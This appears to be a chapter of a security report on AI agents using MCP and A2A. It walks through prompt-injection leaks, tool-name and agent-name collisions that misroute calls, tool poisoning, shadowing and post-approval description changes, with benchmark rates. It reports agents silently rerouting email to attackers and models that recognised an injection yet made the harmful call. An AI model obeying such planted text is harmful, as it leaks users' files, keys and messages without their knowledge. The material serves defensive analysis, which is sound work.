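The theft probably began with an issue title. Khan found failed nightly jobs from January 31 to February 3 that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. On February 10, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working credentials. Khan calls the issue agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline's account explains how the attack could have worked but does not identify a malicious issue.

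Cline made the most thorough changes of any company here. It permanently removed its issue agents, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific version of the source code. It also accepted the blame and wrote that giving an agent a command line while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

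### Why there are so few known victims

One innocent explanation is that researchers found the flaws before attackers did. They usually told the vendor before publishing, and Microsoft had fixed all those in its own products by the time the public learned how they worked. Leaving aside fake tool servers such as postmark-mcp, where the tool itself was malicious, attackers also have easier options, such as stealing a company's email with a fake login page.

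But victims may also be hard to find. Rovo's chat history looked normal after the leak, and a request that carries a stolen document in its web address can look like an ordinary page visit. Supabase says it has no reports of a leak, but it is relying on customers to notice one. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence because Microsoft runs the service and can check its own records, although it also has an interest in the answer.

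The researchers also have a commercial interest in dramatic demonstrations, since Invariant Labs, LayerX, Cato and PromptArmor all sell security products or services. Readers can reasonably discount their language and LayerX's maximum severity score without doubting that the attacks worked. Supabase and Cline confirmed the basic weakness in their own systems, and Microsoft fixed the flaws in Copilot.

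Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four new demonstrations from separate teams in about ten days of July 2026. In one, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The evidence is good that many products can leak data this way, but it gives almost no basis for estimating how often they do.

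### Who is responsible for the combination?

In the calendar case, Anthropic held the user responsible. It said the user had installed both tools and allowed them to run without permission prompts, and should be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software. This position has some merit, because only the user knows which files are sensitive and which tools the work requires, and a program for running commands is plainly powerful. Some developers will also want an agent that reads a task from a calendar and carries it out, and banning that combination would take away something they chose deliberately.

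The argument doesn't apply to most of the other cases. Microsoft and Atlassian built the combinations in Copilot and Rovo themselves, and Rovo could still send data out after an administrator had tried to block it. GitHub's and Supabase's users did choose to install a server, but that single server contained everything the attack needed. Someone who connects an official GitHub tool to an agent may not know that this tool alone makes a leak possible. In Cline's case, the company chose the combination, and the people who downloaded the altered version had no say in it.

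Even in the calendar case, the comparison with other software is weak. Being careful with third-party software mostly means checking that it comes from a trustworthy source and does what it promises, and both tools would have passed because neither was malicious. A calendar application and a command line can also be installed on the same computer for years without the text of an appointment being run as a command. These tools became dangerous together because the host gave the output of one to a model that could call the other. The user agreed to each tool, but not to letting anyone who can add an event to the calendar run programs.

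LayerX says that Claude had no fixed safeguard against passing calendar data to a tool that runs code, and that this should never happen unless the user has given informed consent at least once. A host could meet this modest demand without banning the combination, by asking the user for separate approval when text from an outside source is about to lead to a command, even if the user has already approved both tools. Anthropic could fairly reply that a user who has turned off every prompt would probably turn off this one too, but the user would then at least have made a decision about the combination.

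Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI needs a "shared responsibility" model, which would define who is responsible for each layer of security. At present, each supplier can say that the responsibility lies with someone else. GitHub can't control what else an agent reads, Supabase tells customers to keep real data away, and Anthropic leaves the choice of local tools to the user. Each position is defensible on its own, but together they leave nobody responsible for how data moves between tools. The host's maker is best placed to take on that responsibility, because the host handles every call and its maker sets the defaults. Suppliers can still make their servers less dangerous, for example by shipping them in read-only mode, and users remain responsible for the protections they knowingly switch off.

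## How can a call meant for one tool reach another with the same name?

A model can choose the right tool and still have its call go to the wrong one. The model identifies the tool only by name, and the host then works out which server's function the name refers to, a step called name resolution. If two servers offer tools with the same name, a host that doesn't properly distinguish between them can send the call, along with any private data in its inputs, to the wrong server. Unlike most of the leaks described so far, this one can happen without malicious instructions.

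### From a name to a function

The simplest host keeps a table of tools, with each tool's name as its key. Suppose a user has installed GitHub's server, which offers a tool named push_files for uploading files to a repository, and then installs a second server that also offers push_files. The table can hold only one entry under that name, so the host keeps only one of the two tools, and its code determines which one.

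Now the user asks the agent to upload some code to GitHub, and the model selects GitHub's tool. Which server receives the files depends on the host's rule for duplicates and, under some rules, on the order in which the servers load:

| Host's rule | GitHub's server loads first | Other server loads first |
|---|---|---|
| First listed wins | GitHub's server | Other server |
| Last loaded wins | Other server | GitHub's server |
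| Host refuses duplicates | Neither | Neither |
| Key includes the server's name | GitHub's server | GitHub's server |

If the host keeps only the first or the last tool, the model's choice of server has no effect. Which tool gets the call depends on something like the order of entries in a settings file, which few users would think of as a security setting. Refusing duplicates keeps the files safe, but the user can't upload anything until someone renames a tool or removes a server. It also lets a malicious server disable a trusted tool by copying its name, though the server would not receive the tool's calls. Adding the server's name to the key is the only one of these rules that lets both tools work.

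An MCP call contains only the tool's own name, because the server has no record of any other name the host uses for it. A host that shows the model a longer name, such as mcp_team_push_files, therefore has to convert it back before making the call. Splitting the name at the underscores is unreliable, since the example could mean push_files on a server named "team" or files on a server named "team_push". It is safer to look up the whole name in a table that also records the server.

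The server labels must also differ from each other. ActiveViam's data-analysis software Atoti, which can connect to MCP servers, simplifies server names to make prefixes. Its documentation gives the example of two servers named "pnl-server" and "pnl_server", which end up with the same prefix. Atoti stops at startup in such cases so that it never silently drops a server's tools. The labels should come from the user's settings, since Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) warns hosts not to rely on the name a server reports.

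### How often names collide

Tool names often collide by accident because developers choose plain words for common jobs. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 working servers from two public directories and found that 775 of their 12,643 tools, or about 6%, shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. Some more powerful tools also shared names, with "execute_query" appearing 11 times and "execute_command" eight times.

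These figures don't measure how often a user will encounter a collision, since people install only a few servers and don't pick them at random. The survey is even less useful for estimating the risk of deliberate impersonation, because an attacker can copy the name of a popular tool.

### When the last tool loaded wins

Schulz and colleagues tested the push_files example in April 2025. A user wanted to upload files through the GitHub connector, but a second server had a tool with the same name that sent the files' contents to an attacker. Claude had both tools in its list but could call only the one that had loaded last, which was the second server's.

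A careful user might not have noticed, because the host's list of available tools showed both versions of push_files. Someone checking that GitHub's tool was still installed would have found it there.

Schulz and colleagues also warned that an attacker can add the copied name later. Hosts regularly ask servers for updated lists of tools, so a remote server could offer something useful until it had enough users, then add a tool with the same name as one they already use. If the host picks whichever tool loaded last, calls meant for a program on the user's own machine could then go to the attacker's server without the user restarting anything. Schulz and colleagues reported no test of this attack. MCP lets servers declare that their tool lists may change, but only 226 of the servers in Microsoft's survey did so, and servers can change their lists without declaring it.

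### When the host ignores the server's name

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested ten combinations of host and model. They ran Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4, the only one of the three it supported. They repeated each experiment five times per combination and used OpenAI's logs to compare the tool the model selected with the tool the host ran. They needed this comparison because the outcome looks the same from the outside whether the model picks the wrong tool or the host runs the wrong one.

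Only Cursor sent calls to the wrong server. It showed the model each tool's name with the server's name in front, which could have prevented the error, but it ignored this prefix when the model called a tool. Instead, it ran the first tool with that name in its list, which followed the order of servers in the user's settings file.

In one published log, two servers, email-mcp-server and mcp-tools, both offered a tool named send_email, and email-mcp-server came first in the list. When the user asked for a short email, the model selected the version on mcp-tools, but the reply came from email-mcp-server. The call was misdirected, but the email was not stolen, because email-mcp-server had the role of the victim's server in this run. A theft requires the attacker's server to come first.

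To capture calls, an attacker's server would therefore have had to load before the trusted one in Cursor, but after it in the host that Schulz and colleagues tested. A server that captured calls in one product could receive none in the other if it were installed in the same position.

Five runs per combination are enough to show that a lookup is faulty, because a lookup should behave the same way every time. They are too few to estimate a success rate for anything that depends on the model, and Li and Gao say they did not intend the runs for that purpose.

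They also found a related fault in all four hosts. When a user removes a server, its tools disappear from the current list, but earlier messages may still mention them. If the user returns to that conversation and asks for something similar, and the list has no suitable tool, the model may use an old name from the history. None of the hosts checked that the tool still existed before trying to call it. Windsurf had the fewest such failures and Cline the most.

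The call to the missing tool fails, so this fault alone doesn't deliver data to an impostor. But the host returns the error to the model, which may then choose an unsuitable tool to finish the job. In both faults, the host acted on a name that the model wrote and didn't check it against a reliable record of the installed tools and their sources.

Tool descriptions can add to the confusion by telling the model to call another tool next and giving only its bare name. In a wider survey of public servers, Li and Gao found five with such descriptions. Their developers apparently didn't realize that another server might use the same name. One description told the model to list the user's emails and then use a tool named mark_email_as_handled to remove a message from the inbox.

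### What happened to Cursor's users

Cursor users encountered this fault without an attacker. In *MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly*, a 2025 thread on Cursor's forum, a user had connected GitHub and Linear, a project-management service, which both offered a tool named list_issues. Calls meant for Linear went to GitHub's server, which returned an error because they didn't name a repository owner. When the user reversed the order of the servers, calls meant for GitHub went to Linear. In *MCP Server Tool Collision*, another user reported the same kind of failure with list_tables on Airtable and Supabase.

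Those users noticed because the two tools expected different inputs. A collision is much harder to spot if both tools accept the same inputs, as an impostor tool and its target would. This can also happen without an attacker, when a user runs two copies of one server, each connected to a different account. *MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name* describes this with two accounts on the database service Snowflake. Every query went to the same account and returned a normal answer. The user confirmed the fault by having each tool report which account it was using and by checking logs, which showed that only one server was receiving queries.

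The user who started *CRITICAL BUG* was running commands with full administrator rights on several machines, and calls meant for the second machine always went to the first. A command that is correct on one machine may delete something important on another. The user suggested that this happened because Cursor was storing the short tool name where it should have stored the full one, and support replied that this explanation looked accurate.

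Cursor's support reply in that thread called the fault "a critical issue", but when Li and Gao reported the same behavior to the company's security address, Cursor classified it as a "functional issue". The fault is a security problem even if everyone involved is honest, because it can send an administrator's commands to the wrong machine. The milder label does have some logic, since an attacker would first have to get a server installed and listed ahead of the trusted one.

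### Have the products changed?

Cursor worked on the problem, but it is unclear from posts on its forum whether the fix succeeded. Version 2.2.44, built on December 24, 2025, still had the fault. Two users then reported that version 2.3.21, built on January 2, 2026, worked. Later that month, someone using version 2.3.34 to manage several customers' business systems found that every call still went to one customer's server. The reply in *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system* noted that the successful reports all involved servers on the user's own computer, so the fix might not cover remote ones.

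In *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*, a user of version 2.3.41 reported that calls still went to the wrong server, even though the agent and chat window named the right one. Someone replied that version 2.4 should fix this and asked the user to report back, but the thread ends without an answer.

SpaceX now owns Cursor and has renamed it Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. Smith (2026) describes a rebuilt agent architecture in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. Neither report covers how Grok Build handles duplicate tool names. Li and Gao's result is therefore evidence about the 2025 version of Cursor, and anyone relying on Grok Build can check the current version by testing it with two servers that share a tool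 name.

Claude's behavior seems to have improved sooner. Schulz and colleagues found in April 2025 that Claude could reach only the last tool loaded, but Li and Gao did not find misdirected calls in Claude Desktop. In the mid-2025 thread *Support for multiple instances of the same MCP*, a Cursor user reported that Claude Desktop worked "perfectly" with two database servers that Cursor confused. One user's experience is weak evidence, but it agrees with Li and Gao's controlled test. Microsoft reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds unique prefixes to tool names.

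A single product can also handle duplicate names differently for different kinds of tools. According to Microsoft's 2025 survey, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, raises an error when two MCP servers offer the same tool name. But when functions that developers define in their own code share a name, version 0.20.0 by default only gives a warning and keeps the last one. This warning mattered in a study of agents that share a name.

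### Agents with the same name

Some hosts pass whole tasks to other agents, often through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different developers work together. Each agent publishes a description of itself, called an Agent Card, that includes its name. A host uses the card much as it uses a tool's metadata, and creates a local entry from it for sending the agent work. A2A requires every card to have a name but describes it as a label for people to read. It doesn't require names to be unique, and it doesn't give agents a permanent identifier.

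*Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kumar, September 2026) examines what happens when a host uses the name on an agent's card to decide where to send a task. Suppose a company connects its own agent, named "payments", and an outside partner's agent to the same host. If the partner's agent changes the name on its card to "payments", a task addressed to "payments" may go to the partner's agent instead. The partner doesn't need the company agent's password or signing key to do this.

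For the attack to compromise confidential data or the answer the user receives, Kumar lists five conditions, all of them necessary:

1. The host has admitted both agents to the same system. A name collision does not get an attacker's agent admitted.
2. The attacker controls the name on an admitted agent's card, either as its owner or by breaking into it.
3. The host's rule for duplicates favors the attacker's agent, for example because it comes first in a list or replaces an earlier entry.
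4. A user, program or model later selects the agent by that name. A program that always sends to a fixed address is not exposed.
5. The trusted agent may receive data or do things that the attacker's agent may not. If the two are equally trusted with every task, a misdirected one is only an error.

The first condition rules out an attack by an anonymous stranger on the internet, but it is easier to meet in marketplaces, partnerships between companies and other systems that admit agents from several owners.

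Kumar found the fault in specific versions of seven open-source projects, maintained by six organizations. Six of the projects contact agents directly. Kumar tested these by giving two agents the same name and checking which one each project selected for a request meant for the trusted agent. All six selected the untrusted agent when the order favored it.

| Software tested | What the software derived from the agent's name | Which agent received the request |
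|---|---|---|
| Google Agent Development Kit, Python 2.8.0 | Local agent name | First listed |
| Google Agent Development Kit, TypeScript 2.0.0 | Local agent name | First listed |
| BeeAI Framework 0.1.83 | Tool for handing over work | First listed |
| UiPath LangChain 0.17.3 | Tool name | Last added |
| Mozilla Any-Agent 1.18.0 | Tool name | Last added |
| AutoDev 2.4.1 | Key in a table of connections | Last added |
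| Solace Agent Mesh 1.28.8 | Address for messages | Depends on the settings |

When two agents had the same name, three of the projects kept the first and three kept the last. Either rule can also misdirect a call to push_files. Google's Python kit printed a warning about the duplicate but still used it. Any-Agent was running on OpenAI's toolkit with its default setting, which also warned and carried on. A warning gives little protection if the program keeps sending out tasks, especially when nobody is watching its output.

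Solace Agent Mesh instead sends messages through a broker, a program that holds them until the recipient collects them. Two agents with the same name shared one address. Depending on the broker's settings, the attacker's agent might collect the trusted agent's messages, wait as a backup, or block their delivery. Kumar confirmed that the software sent messages to the shared address but did not test which agent would collect them in a working system.

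In the tests of Google's kits, Kumar gave both agents the same local name by hand, which an outsider might not be able to do. An attacker could plausibly create the same clash through a registry of agents, because Google's code for connecting to one takes names from the agents' cards. But Kumar did not show that someone with few privileges could add or change the necessary record in a real Google Cloud project, and therefore describes the result as a routing weakness rather than a complete remote attack.

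The same practice has spread through example code. Kumar found at least six places in A2A's official samples where the code stored a connection under the name on the agent's card and later used that name to send tasks. A GitHub search for the exact line of code returned 100 matching files from 83 repositories. Many were tutorials or copies of the same sample, so the count is weak evidence of how many working products have the fault. But a developer could introduce it by following the examples.

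### What the wrong agent receives

An agent that receives a misdirected task can see everything the host sends with it, such as the user's instructions, parts of documents and earlier conversation. It can also send back an answer, which the host will treat as coming from the trusted agent. If the trusted agent handles payments, a false answer could be as serious as the leak.

Kumar separately tested whether the attacker's agent would also receive the trusted agent's credentials, and did not see this happen. In most of the tests, the host selected the attacker's entire entry, including its address and connection settings, and did not use the trusted agent's entry. A fake key set up for the trusted agent therefore never appeared in requests to the attacker's agent. UiPath's software did send one of the host's credentials to an intermediate service, but Kumar did not show that it reached the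 attacker's agent.

A lookalike that receives a misdirected push_files call should likewise get the files but not the GitHub access token, which is normally stored in the settings of GitHub's server. That is still a serious leak if the files contain private code or passwords.

Solace may again be an exception. Its software attaches the caller's settings to each message, and these could include access tokens or permissions the user has delegated. The attacker's agent would get them only if the company had put them in the settings and the broker delivered the message to that agent.

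The collision alone also did not give the attacker's agent direct use of the trusted agent's tools. With UiPath and BeeAI, the attacker's agent returned an answer that reached a model with access to a tool belonging to the host. The model then called that tool, but Kumar had scripted it to do so. The test shows that an attacker's text can reach such a model, where it becomes an ordinary prompt injection. It did not measure how often a real model would obey that text.

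Kumar chose projects by looking for this fault, so the seven affected implementations don't show how common it is across agent software. Kumar also tested particular versions, which the maintainers may since have changed. The tests give stronger evidence that the shared name causes the misrouting. With AutoDev, giving the attacker's agent a different name sent the request back to the trusted agent. The same change worked in the official sample code, and rejecting duplicate names there stopped the request before either agent received it. Kumar did not test different names with UiPath or BeeAI.

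### Keeping the identity that the host approved

Kumar also examined seven implementations that did not silently replace one agent with another, so it is hard to blame the protocol alone. Five reject duplicate names: Microsoft's Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's Agent Framework for Python, the Java and Go versions of Google's kit, and the Strands Agents SDK for TypeScript. Strands also rejects names that become identical once it standardizes their spelling. The python-a2a library adds a suffix to later duplicates, and Agno routes tasks by an identifier that the operator controls.

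Google's kit had the fault in two programming languages but not in Java or Go, although the same protocol was available to all four. In Java and Go, the developer gives each remote agent a local name, so an agent cannot use the text in its card to take another agent's place.

Safer designs require the host to send each call using the same identity it accepted at enrollment. When a user or administrator approves an agent or tool server, the host should record an identifier for it and tie that identifier to something the agent or server can't simply choose, such as the approved address, an authenticated account or a signing key. The host should then use that record to route every later call. The name can still appear on the screen and in the text the model reads, but changing it should not change where calls are sent.

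A permanent identifier would need proof that it belongs to the agent, because an attacker could otherwise copy it as easily as a name. The host should establish which agent it is contacting before attaching any credentials, and it should reject an update that unexpectedly changes the agent's identity. If a system has to accept names alone, Kumar recommends that it reject duplicates, including near-duplicates that the software would treat as identical. Adding a suffix to duplicate names, as python-a2a does, prevents one agent from silently replacing another, but the names users see may then change as agents are added and removed.

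Developers can test for name collisions without an attacker by registering two harmless tools or agents under the same name, calling each one, and repeating the test with the registration order reversed. The system passes if each call reaches the intended recipient both times, or if it rejects the duplicate with a clear error. The reversed run is essential because a host that always keeps the first tool will appear to work whenever the test calls that tool.

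The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists name collisions among the security problems seen in practice. Better routing would prevent the collisions described here, but it only ensures that a call reaches the tool the model selected. If the model selects a lookalike tool because of its description, a host that routes calls correctly will still send that tool the user's files.

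## How can a tool's description divert work from a trusted tool?

The model chooses tools by their descriptions, and each server supplies its own. An attacker can therefore influence the choice with ordinary sentences in a tool's description, without copying a trusted tool's name.

Suppose a user has a trusted server with a tool for sending email, then adds a second server that an attacker controls. The attacker could use the second server's metadata in several ways:

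| Method | What the attacker writes | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Selection manipulation | A description that makes the attacker's own email tool look like the better choice | Calls the attacker's tool, which receives the message |
| Tool poisoning | Instructions to the model, hidden in a tool's metadata | Does something the user didn't ask for, such as reading a private file |
| Tool shadowing | False information about the trusted email tool, placed in another tool's description | Calls the trusted tool but changes the inputs, such as the recipient |

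Tool shadowing is a form of tool poisoning, but it is harder to notice because the attacker's tool never has to run. A user watching for calls to an unfamiliar tool would see only calls to the trusted one. Selection manipulation may involve no hidden instructions, and honest developers also write descriptions to help the model choose their tools, so the text alone may not show whether a tool is malicious.

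### The disclosure of April 2025

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" and reported two experiments with Cursor. In the first, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also accepted a text input, and its description contained hidden instructions for what the model should put there.

When the user asked for a sum, the agent read two private files and passed their contents to the tool. One was Cursor's MCP settings file, which often contains credentials for other servers. The other was an SSH key, which can give access to other computers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded version of its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

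The second experiment added a trusted email server. The malicious server again offered a tool for adding numbers, but its description now contained false information about the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had specified another recipient. It never mentioned the change, which appeared only in the inputs to the email call. A check on the email tool's identity would have passed because the agent called the genuine tool.

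Invariant Labs argued that the same attack would work on any host that didn't properly check or display descriptions, though it published results only for Cursor. The experiments show that the attacks worked on Cursor in 2025, but they didn't measure how often.

A poisoned description can also have no effect until a trigger appears in the conversation. In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits described one that made the model forward the whole conversation to an attacker after the user typed a chosen everyday phrase. According to Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), an attacker could instead choose a trigger such as an access key or a financial identifier to collect only the more valuable conversations. A brief test of the tool might never set off the attack.

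### Descriptions that change after approval

A server can change a tool's description after a reviewer approves it, so even a careful review covers only the version the reviewer read. Security researchers often call such a change a "rug pull".

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 7, 2025) demonstrated this with an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and an untrusted second server. The second server changed its description after the user had approved it, and the attack then extracted the user's message history. The second server needed no access to WhatsApp because the agent already had it. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because it protects messages in transit between devices, and the agent read them after decryption. Willison found this demonstration "even more concerning" than the poisoned adding tool.

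On June 30, 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a similar attack on a company's finance department. The department's agent has three tools: a database of approved vendors, an Outlook connection, and an outside service that checks vendors' bank details. A manager has approved the outside service, but nobody has done a separate security review. The attack has four stages:

1. Someone updates the outside service. Its name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description that the model reads now contains hidden instructions.
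2. The new description takes effect. In some configurations, a changed description doesn't trigger another approval.
3. An analyst asks the agent a routine question about a supplier. Following the hidden instructions, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its call to the outside service.
4. The service returns a believable answer and sends the summary to the attacker.

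The analyst sees a normal reply, and with default settings there may be no alert. Each action looks legitimate on its own, since the analyst has permission to see the invoices and the company has approved sending data to the service. The new description causes a leak by getting the agent to combine these actions, as the malicious tax document did in the earlier demonstration. But the finance department didn't have to open a malicious document this time, because the attacker's text came with a tool it already used.

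It is unclear whether this has happened to a real company. Microsoft says these techniques were observed in 2026 "against a growing range of enterprise agents", but it gives no number of cases and names no affected organization. It also sells the security products its post recommends. The Hacker News (2026) describes the invoice case as an example built to show the pattern. Microsoft's incident responders may well have seen such attacks, but the post doesn't include enough evidence to count one as a documented theft.

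### Persuading the model to choose another tool

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 2,000 attack cases. They started with 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding a scientific paper or planning a visit to a national park, and created malicious versions of the tools involved. They ran the tools and checked whether each attack achieved its goal, for instance by looking for a changed file.

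Some of the malicious tools had lookalike names, made by adding a short suffix to the trusted tool's name. The researchers call this "name collision", but the two names are different, so it isn't the fault in the host's own code that sent Cursor's calls to the wrong server. Other malicious tools had a sentence of praise added to their descriptions. The team tested both methods only in combination with a second attack, which began once the model had called the malicious tool:

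| How the tool attracted the call | Second attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Instructions in a fake error message | 14.6% |
| Promotional description | Instructions in a fake error message | 30.4% |
| Promotional description | Instructions that pretended to come from the user | 32.4% |
| Promotional description | A request for unnecessary information | 42.5% |

With the same fake error message, the promotional description worked about twice as often as the lookalike name. This suggests that descriptions matter more than names, but in the published examples the promoted tool has the trusted tool's exact name, so the result may partly depend on how the test software handled duplicate names.

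The combined rates can also hide how often the model chose the wrong tool. The promotional description with the fake error succeeded against GPT-5 in only 1.25% of cases. With the request for unnecessary information instead, the attack succeeded in 86.25% of cases, and it could succeed only if GPT-5 called the malicious tool. GPT-5 apparently chose the malicious tool often but usually ignored the fake error. A malicious tool that simply kept whatever the user sent would need only the promotional description.

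Attackers can use more refined methods than a single sentence of praise. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write more effective names and descriptions for malicious tools. They rewarded the model when an agent serving a simulated user chose the malicious tool and passed it private context, meaning the user's request, the earlier conversation or the list of installed tools. They then tested the resulting names and descriptions on new simulated users.

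The training used agents based on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model. New agents running the same model chose the malicious tool 86% to 92% of the time, depending on the type of context the attacker wanted. GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, which were not used in the training, still chose it 56% to 85% of the time. When they did, they usually passed it a close copy of the user's request or conversation.

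Jia and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a list of twenty tools, one of them malicious. Claude Code chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. This rate was lower than with the GPT models, which may reflect better resistance, but the test also had more competing tools and used a different version of the attack.

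These descriptions present the tool as a normal part of the work and the private context as information it needs, without using obvious commands. This helps explain why four detectors missed nearly all of them. The attack depends on the user installing the malicious tool. All the simulated users had already installed it, so the rates don't include the chance that a real user would avoid it.

### How often do models follow poisoned descriptions?

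Zhang and colleagues also tested instructions placed directly in tool descriptions. On average, the attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time, but the rate ranged from zero for Llama 3.3 70B to 66.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. Another benchmark, MCPTox, focuses on this method, with 1,312 test cases built around 353 tools from 45 real servers. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that MCPTox covered 20 agents and found success rates of up to 72.8%. MCPTox counted an attack as successful if the model produced the call the attacker wanted, whether or not the call would have caused harm.

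The host also affects how well these attacks work. In *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 114 malicious servers covering 19 attack methods and six goals, such as stealing data or deleting files. They ran each server five times with each of five models in Cursor and two in Claude Desktop, so each method's success rate for a given host and model comes from 30 runs.

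One method used only a poisoned description, which told the model to misuse the host's built-in tools, such as those for reading files and running commands. It succeeded in 40% to 67% of runs in Cursor, depending on the model, but never in Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop was vulnerable, however, when the description instead led the model to pass particular inputs to malicious code on the server. That attack succeeded 77% to 80% of the time in Claude Desktop and 80% to 100% in Cursor.

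Malicious code that needed no special inputs worked every time in both hosts. The model called the tool for an ordinary reason and the code did the harm, so even a model that recognized every poisoned description would have been vulnerable. Huang and colleagues didn't test attacks between servers, so their results don't show how often shadowing another server's tool would succeed.

Models may be more likely to follow instructions in a tool's description than in its results. In attacks targeting Cursor's built-in tools, GPT-5 followed instructions in a description in 40% of runs and in a tool's result in 3.3%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with different software. Their attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 48.9% of the time through descriptions and 1.3% or less through fake errors or fake user messages in results. A plausible explanation is that models need descriptions to learn how tools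 work, and so have more reason to follow the instructions in them. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails may therefore do little to protect it from poisoned metadata.

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran the broadest test, combining 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks. Frameworks are the software that developers use to connect models to tools, and the 12 include OpenAI's plain API. Each agent had a trusted server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a fake secret. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 produced a usable result, and the attack succeeded in 2,113 of these, or 22.9%.

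They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a call that served the attacker, even if no secret left the machine. In 290 cases, for example, the agent only read the planted file. The test server confirmed receiving the secret in 255 cases, or 2.8% of the usable results. In another 1,067 cases, the agent called one of the malicious server's tools, which recorded the call without contacting the internet. A real attacker's tool could have sent on whatever it received, so the rate of actual theft would probably be between 2.8% and 22.9%.

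The choice of framework made little difference overall. Nine of the twelve had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none checked descriptions for hidden instructions. One of the others, Pydantic AI, had a lower rate of 16.6% because it happened to reject duplicate tool names.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported problems to four organizations, and all four declined to treat them as flaws in their own software. LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as it receives it, and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft said that the documentation for AutoGen, its agent framework, describes MCP servers as trusted. It is reasonable to expect developers to choose their servers carefully, but a server can become malicious after a company has chosen it, as in the invoice example.

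The choice of model mattered much more. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8 of 530 cases, and in 223 it explicitly refused and pointed to the poisoned description. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

### Do newer and more capable models resist better?

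Some newer models are more resistant than older ones, but newer models aren't consistently safer. The table compares older and newer models from the same company within the same test. A lower rate means better resistance.

| Study | Models compared | Attack | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 | All 45 scenarios | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Mistral Large 2 and 3 | All 45 scenarios | 21.6% | 43.7% |
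| Huang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 in Cursor | Poisoned description, built-in tools | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 in Claude Desktop | Instructions in a result, malicious second tool | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B | Average of 12 attack types | 23.4% | 46.6% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 | Description written to win selection | 56–65% | 67–85% |

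Zhang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. One reason is that most of these attacks require the model to complete a task, such as finding a file and copying a phone number from it. A weak model may try to obey and fail, which the test counts as resistance. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, for example, attacks on Gemma 3 27B succeeded only 4.1% of the time. The researchers didn't measure how well the models did the same tasks without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the low rate was due to good judgment rather than poor tool use.

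The recent Claude models show that a model can be both capable and resistant. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute these differences mainly to how much each company invests in safety training. Their explanation fits the contrast between Anthropic and Mistral, but they had no direct evidence about the training.

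These low rates may also overstate how well the models would resist a new attack. The 45 scenarios came from published techniques, which the companies could have used in training, and the researchers didn't adapt them to each model. Jia and colleagues did optimize their descriptions, which succeeded in 22 of 100 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 even though they were optimized against a different model. The team didn't test Fable 5, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, so it's unknown whether those models would do as well against text written to defeat them.

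### What does a success rate mean?

An attack that rarely succeeds can still be a serious risk if the attacker gets many attempts. A poisoned description can provide those attempts, because the model may read it in every conversation while the tool is installed.

Suppose one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, meaning that its result has no connection to the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.99, so the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.13. The chance of at least one success is therefore

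1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

With a success rate of 0.4%, like Claude Fable 5's, the same calculation gives about 55%. With a rate of 50%, close to Amazon Nova Pro's, two attempts give 75%.

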